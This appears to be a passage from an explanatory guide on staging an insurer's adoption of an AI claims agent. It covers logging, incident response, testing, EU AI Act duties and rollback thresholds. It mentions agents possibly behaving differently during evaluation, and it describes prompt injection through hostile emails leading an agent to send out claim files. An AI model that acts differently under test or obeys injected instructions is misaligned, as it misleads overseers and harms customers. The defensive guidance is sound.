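A complete log of the context window is a second copy of the claim files, including customers' addresses, bank details and injuries, but the claim store's permissions don't protect this copy. ASD's ACSC warns that gathering so much sensitive information in one place makes an agent system an attractive target.

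The insurer can log a reference to each retrieved document, with its version, instead of copying the text. That works only while the original exists, so the insurer has to stop anyone from permanently deleting an e-mail that the agent has read. It can also mask card numbers before logging them, let only a few investigators open full conversations, and record each time they do.

How long the insurer keeps conversations matters as much as who can read them. Keeping full text for a year instead of 30 days gives a thief about twelve times as much to steal. A reasonable compromise is to delete conversations after a month or two but keep the short records of tool calls, identities and refusals for longer. The insurer could not then fully reconstruct an attack discovered six months later. That seems acceptable for household claims, provided staff can freeze deletion as soon as they suspect an incident.

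Full logs also record how each handler works. If managers use them to judge performance, staff may go back to unapproved chatbots, where the insurer has no log.

### When something gets through

Suppose an alert shows that the agent has e-mailed two claim files to an unknown address and has a suspicious payment on hold. The insurer should respond in this order:

1. **Suspend credentials.** Cancel the agent's keys and stop its running tasks. Handlers take over its claims.
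2. **Block outgoing traffic.** Stop its e-mail, web requests and payments, including messages already waiting to leave.
3. **Preserve logs.** Copy the logs, the agent's stored memory and the documents it read to storage that the agent cannot reach, and freeze deletion. Restarting or cleaning up first could destroy the evidence.
4. **Reverse actions.** Cancel the held payment and restore altered records. Remove the hostile e-mail from the search index, along with any notes the agent made from it, or the next session may repeat the attack.
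5. **Inform those affected.** Tell the two customers what left the company and what they can do about it, and notify the regulator where the law requires it. Reporting deadlines can be short, so one person should start on this while others are still repairing records.

The first two steps are urgent enough to automate. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. A false alarm would leave handlers doing the agent's work for an hour, which is far less harmful than letting a compromised agent continue while someone reads the log.

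A daily log review is fast enough for payments that are held for a day, but it would come too late for the two claim files. Free-text e-mails to outsiders therefore need approval before they are sent.

ASD's ACSC advises organisations to test their response procedures. The insurer can do this on an ordinary working day by switching the agent off and checking whether staff can cancel its keys, trace its last 20 actions and process claims without it.

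## How should an organisation stage its adoption?

An insurer that can still process claims with its AI agent switched off can introduce the agent slowly and stop at any stage where the benefits no longer justify the risk. Much of that risk depends on which task the insurer automates, what data the task needs and who supplies the system, which are all decisions it makes before installing any filters.

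### Choosing the task

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies consider agents suitable for repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. They also recommend considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including reducing it. Suppose 15,000 customers a year ask the insurer how their claim is going. An automatic text message at each step would prevent many of these questions, and a web page that reads the claims database could answer most of the rest. Neither needs a language model, which might invent a payment date. A model is more useful where customers' wording varies too much for fixed rules, as with the pipe that had dripped since spring.

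For the tasks that remain, the insurer can make a rough estimate of what automation is worth:

yearly gain = N × (s − c − pL) − F

Here N is the number of tasks a year, s the staff cost each task saves, c the cost of running and reviewing it, p the chance of a costly mistake, L the average loss from such a mistake, and F the yearly cost of building, testing and monitoring the system.

In the workload from the last section, the agent makes 18 payments a day without a handler, or 4,500 in a year of 250 working days. If each payment saves five minutes of a handler's time at £30 an hour, the annual saving is £11,250 before any costs. The agent also makes 342 notes, status changes and standard letters a day. At two minutes each, these save £85,500 a year. Permission to make payments is the most dangerous permission at stage C, but it accounts for only about 12% of the total saving.

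The insurer may not need an agent for payments. A model without tools can read the invoice number and the amount, and ordinary software can then apply the five payment rules. An agent mainly adds the freedom to choose which payment to request, which is what an attacker wants to exploit. The insurer should therefore leave agent payments until last, and drop them if a fixed workflow is enough.

### Is "low-risk only" too cautious?

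The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, because security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature. They say organisations should therefore expect surprises and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Yet the same document recommends human approval, as well as agreement among several agents, for high-stakes actions, even though an organisation that followed the advice would not give such actions to an agent. The agencies may expect some organisations to go further than they advise. They also want designers to make sure that an agent approved for low-risk work cannot move on to riskier work by itself.

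Rittenhouse and Johnson, whose guidance Help Net Security covered, write for companies that already have agents running or in development. They divide the work by action instead of by task. High-impact actions always go to a person, while low-impact actions run unattended if the system's confidence is high. An agent could then work on a sensitive claim as long as a person approved the important steps. This is more practical than a ban, but the confidence score is a weak safeguard, because a forged e-mail can mislead a model without lowering its confidence.

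Many companies already use agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, run from May 4 to June 8. McKinsey defined agents as AI systems that have real-world effects and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share was 22%, almost unchanged. Weighting the two groups by their number of respondents gives about 29% overall.

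The share was much lower in every individual function. It was highest in IT, where 12% reported scaling agents, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Agents are therefore common in large companies but usually confined to a few departments.

The survey counts respondents, who came from 97 countries and described their own employers. Scaling does not necessarily mean working unsupervised, and the figures don't show how risky the tasks were. Only 44 respondents worked in insurance, so one answer moves that industry's results by more than two percentage points.

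The survey's best argument for wider use comes from 92 respondents whom McKinsey calls high performers. They attributed at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and described its value as significant. In most functions, they were more than three times as likely as others to report scaling agents. But well-run, profitable companies may find agents easier to adopt, so the comparison can't show that agents produced the profit. High performers were also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output, and to be working on the risk of unauthorised actions.

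Across McKinsey's whole sample, 37% of respondents reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same as the year before, although agent use in large companies had grown by 13 percentage points. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI and has no obvious reason to understate the benefits. On this evidence, an insurer that waits a year before giving an agent more power probably loses little.

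The insurer can argue that small payments to registered accounts, held for a day, are low-risk, but a burglary report is sensitive whatever the payment limit. To stay within the agencies' advice, the stage C agent would have to work from invoice numbers, claim statuses and letter templates, without opening the claim file. If the insurer wants the agent to read whole files, a named manager should record why the benefit justifies going beyond the advice.

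### Data, prerequisites and suppliers

The insurer should sort its data before it connects anything. Policy wording is public and can go into the context window at stage A. Repair-cost tables and handlers' guidance are internal, and claim files are personal, so all of these have to wait for stage B and its permission checks. Even then, bank details and any mention of injuries or suspected fraud should stay out of the context window unless the task is impossible without them.

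An appendix to the agencies' guidance lists what an organisation should have in place before it adopts agents. Most of it is ordinary security: strong authentication, access limited to specific resources and times, credentials that expire when a job ends, isolated environments, rate limits and a tested incident plan. An insurer whose handlers share one login already falls short of this list, and an agent would inherit the weakness.

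According to the appendix, organisations should also use only components whose owner fully understands them and accepts their risks. Taken literally, this would exclude every large language model, since nobody can fully explain how one reaches its output. A workable version would require the owner to know everything the component can read, change or trigger.

For third-party software, the agencies recommend a register of trusted components, an approved list of tools and versions, and a software bill of materials (an inventory of a product's parts). Suppliers often offer other reassurances, which are easy to overrate.

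| What the supplier offers | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A security certificate, such as ISO/IEC 27001 | An auditor has checked how the supplier manages information security, within a stated scope | Whether the model obeys an instruction in a repairer's e-mail |
| A score for resisting attacks | How one version did against one set of attacks | How it does with the insurer's tools, after an update, or against an adaptive attacker |
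| A filter's error rates | How often it was wrong on the supplier's test set | How often it blocks customers who write about burglary or arson |
| A claim to comply with the EU AI Act | The supplier has compared its product with some version of the rules | Whether anyone independent agrees, and whether the insurer's own use complies |

The last claim needs particular care in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. A supplier that advertises a certificate for those rules should be able to name the standard it is based on.

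ASD's ACSC warns that the results of agent evaluations can vary with small changes in wording or between scenarios, and may only partly reflect real conditions. It says this makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". The same limits apply to the insurer's own tests, but those at least use the insurer's documents, tools and permissions.

The insurer's contract with the supplier should cover what testing can't check. It should state how long the supplier keeps the insurer's text and whether the supplier trains models on it. It should also require the supplier to report security incidents promptly, let the insurer export its logs, and give warning before changing or retiring a model. Without that warning, the insurer may try to go back to the version it tested and find that it no longer exists.

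### What to test before launch

The insurer should test a complete copy of the system that cannot reach real customers or accounts.

| Part of the test | What the insurer uses | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 600 questions from past calls and letters, with answers a claims manager has approved | A reply that contradicts the policy |
| Harmless messages that sound alarming | 300 accounts of burglaries, fires and injuries, in every language customers commonly use | A refusal |
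| Hostile messages and documents | Jailbreaks and injected instructions, with many attempts at each | Any attempt that produces a forbidden reply or action |
| Things that break | A missing report, two documents that disagree, a tool that stops responding | The assistant guesses instead of stopping and asking a person |
| Controls without the model | Forged payment requests sent straight to the payment software | Any payment |

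The number of ordinary questions depends on how rare an error the insurer wants to rule out. If one answer in 200 is wrong, the chance that a test of n questions contains no errors is

0.995ⁿ

which falls below 5% at n = 598. A clean run of 600 questions is therefore reasonable evidence that the error rate is below one in 200. A clean run of 50 would be compatible with a rate of almost 6%. Both figures assume that the test questions resemble what customers actually ask.

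A single run also misses faults that appear only occasionally. If a model gets a question wrong one time in 20, it will pass a single run 95% of the time, and the insurer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Repeating all 600 questions that often would produce 35,400 answers to mark. The insurer would do better to repeat only the few dozen questions where a wrong answer would be expensive.

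Repetition matters more for hostile items, because an attacker needs only one success. ASD's ACSC recommends sampling several responses to the same prompt to show the full range of an agent's behaviour. The insurer should count an attack as successful if any attempt works, because an average would hide a single success. The agencies also suggest varying how much autonomy the agent has, which tools it can use and whether other agents are present.

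The organisation should hide about a third of the test questions from the people who adjust the system prompt. Otherwise they will gradually fit the prompt to the test, and the score will improve more than the assistant does.

The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. A test can therefore make an agent look safer than it is, which is one reason to follow testing with a closely supervised pilot on real work.

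A test result applies only to the system that the insurer tested. The insurer should repeat the whole test when it changes models, even if the supplier describes the new model as an improvement. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for example, did worse than the older Opus 5 against an adaptive attacker in coding tasks. After adding a tool, the insurer should repeat the hostile items and the forged requests. After adding a source of documents, it should repeat the ordinary questions and the injected instructions. It should also run the smaller standing test every week to catch unannounced filter updates.

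### What EU law requires in late 2026

The EU AI Act covers providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever they are established (text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A British insurer that opens its assistant to customers in Ireland would therefore come under it.

The Act also uses the word "provider" more broadly than the AI industry usually does. The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* covers an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. An insurer that builds its own branded assistant on a rented model is probably both the assistant's provider and its deployer.

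| Date | Duty | Does it affect the insurer's assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025, in a weaker form since July 27, 2026 | Support staff's AI literacy | Yes |
| August 2, 2026 | Design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | Yes, as provider |
| December 2, 2026 | Mark AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2, 2026 | Probably, as provider |
| December 2, 2026 | Do not use AI to create sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Only if someone misuses it |
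| December 2, 2027 | Follow the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Not for household claims |
| August 2, 2028 | Follow the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products listed in Annex I | No |

The duty on AI literacy applies to every deployer, whatever the risk. Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July they only have to "take measures to support" its development, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union relaxed the duty after businesses complained that it did not suit every organisation. The measures must take account of what staff already know and whom the system affects. For the insurer, an hour spent approving and refusing sample payments would be more useful than a slide show about how language models work.

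The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that the transparency duties in Article 50 began to apply on August 2. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) explains that providers must design systems so that users know they are dealing with AI. A clear notice at the top of the chat window would be the simplest way to do this. A new assistant must meet the marking rule from its first day, because only systems that were already on the market have until December to comply. Deployers have separate duties if they publish deepfakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but the insurer's assistant should produce neither.

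Article 26 contains the longest list of deployer duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and, when a risk appears, suspend it and inform those concerned. They must also keep logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Article 26*. Employers must tell staff and their representatives before they use such a system at work, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out.

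Annex III covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention household claims. It also covers AI that evaluates workers' performance, so the insurer could bring itself under these rules by having the assistant rate its handlers, even if nothing changed for customers.

A high-risk system already in service before the rules begin is largely exempt until its design changes significantly. If a health insurer introduces a pricing assistant in mid-2027, giving it new tools in 2028 might end the exemption. A staged rollout therefore needs a legal check at every stage. Data protection law also remains in force under the Act, and it applies as soon as customers type personal details into the chat at stage A.

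### The insurer's rollout

ASD's ACSC recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. The insurer could do this in seven steps.

| Step | Condition for starting | Condition for stepping back |
|---|---|---|
| A: answer one customer in ten | No wrong answer in 600 test questions, and no more than three refusals in 300 harmless messages | Three or more wrong answers in a month |
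| A: answer all customers | No more than two wrong answers in 500 live replies | Four or more wrong answers in a monthly sample of 200 |
| B: retrieve files for one team of handlers | No passage from another claim in 1,000 attempts by test users | One passage from another claim |
| B: retrieve files for all handlers | No serious error in 300 summaries that handlers have checked against the file | Three or more serious errors in a monthly sample of 100 |
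| C: prepare actions that a handler carries out | The payment software refuses all 200 forged requests | Handlers correct more than one action in 50 in a week |
| C: add notes and send standard letters alone | Over 30 days, handlers correct no more than one note or letter in 200 | One letter to the wrong person |
| C: pay up to £100 alone, and later up to £500 | Handlers would have made 300 consecutive prepared payments unchanged | One payment to a wrong account |

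Some of these limits are rates and others are single events because the controls behind them differ. A model will sometimes give a wrong answer. If one answer in 200 is wrong, the insurer would get about two wrong answers a week, and closing the chat after each one would make it useless. Permission checks and payment rules are deterministic, so if retrieval returns even one passage from another customer's claim, the software has a fault, and the insurer should switch off retrieval until it has found the fault.

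The insurer has to set the rates so that chance alone rarely triggers them. If one reply in 200 is wrong, a monthly sample of 200 will contain four or more wrong replies only about 2% of the time, so a trigger set at four should cause a false alarm about once every four years. If the error rate rises to 3%, the sample has about an 85% chance of revealing it in the first month. If it rises to only 1%, the chance is about 14% in any one month, and the rise could go unnoticed for half a year. A larger sample would make small rises easier to detect. Checking 200 replies at two minutes each takes less than seven hours a month, so the insurer could double the sample.

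The condition for payments is weaker than it looks, because after 300 correct payments the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 45 wrong payments a year. The condition is acceptable only because the five payment rules and the one-day hold limit the loss from each mistake. At 18 payments a day, the insurer would reach 300 payments in about 17 working days, and it could wait for 1,000 without much inconvenience.

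Stepping back means returning to the previous row of the table, which usually still leaves a useful service. One named manager should have authority to order it without calling a meeting, and software should do it automatically after a wrong payment. The insurer should also keep earlier versions of its system prompt, settings and document index so that it can restore a combination that worked.

It also needs people who can take the work back. In the McKinsey survey, 39% of respondents at organisations that use AI expected it to reduce their workforce in the coming year, although only 14% reported that it had done so in the past year. Handlers would need about 13 hours to do the 360 actions the agent takes unattended each day. If an insurer has cut those hours from its staffing, it can't withdraw the agent without making customers wait. It should therefore keep enough trained staff to cover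 the work of nearly two full-time handlers, perhaps people who normally do other work.
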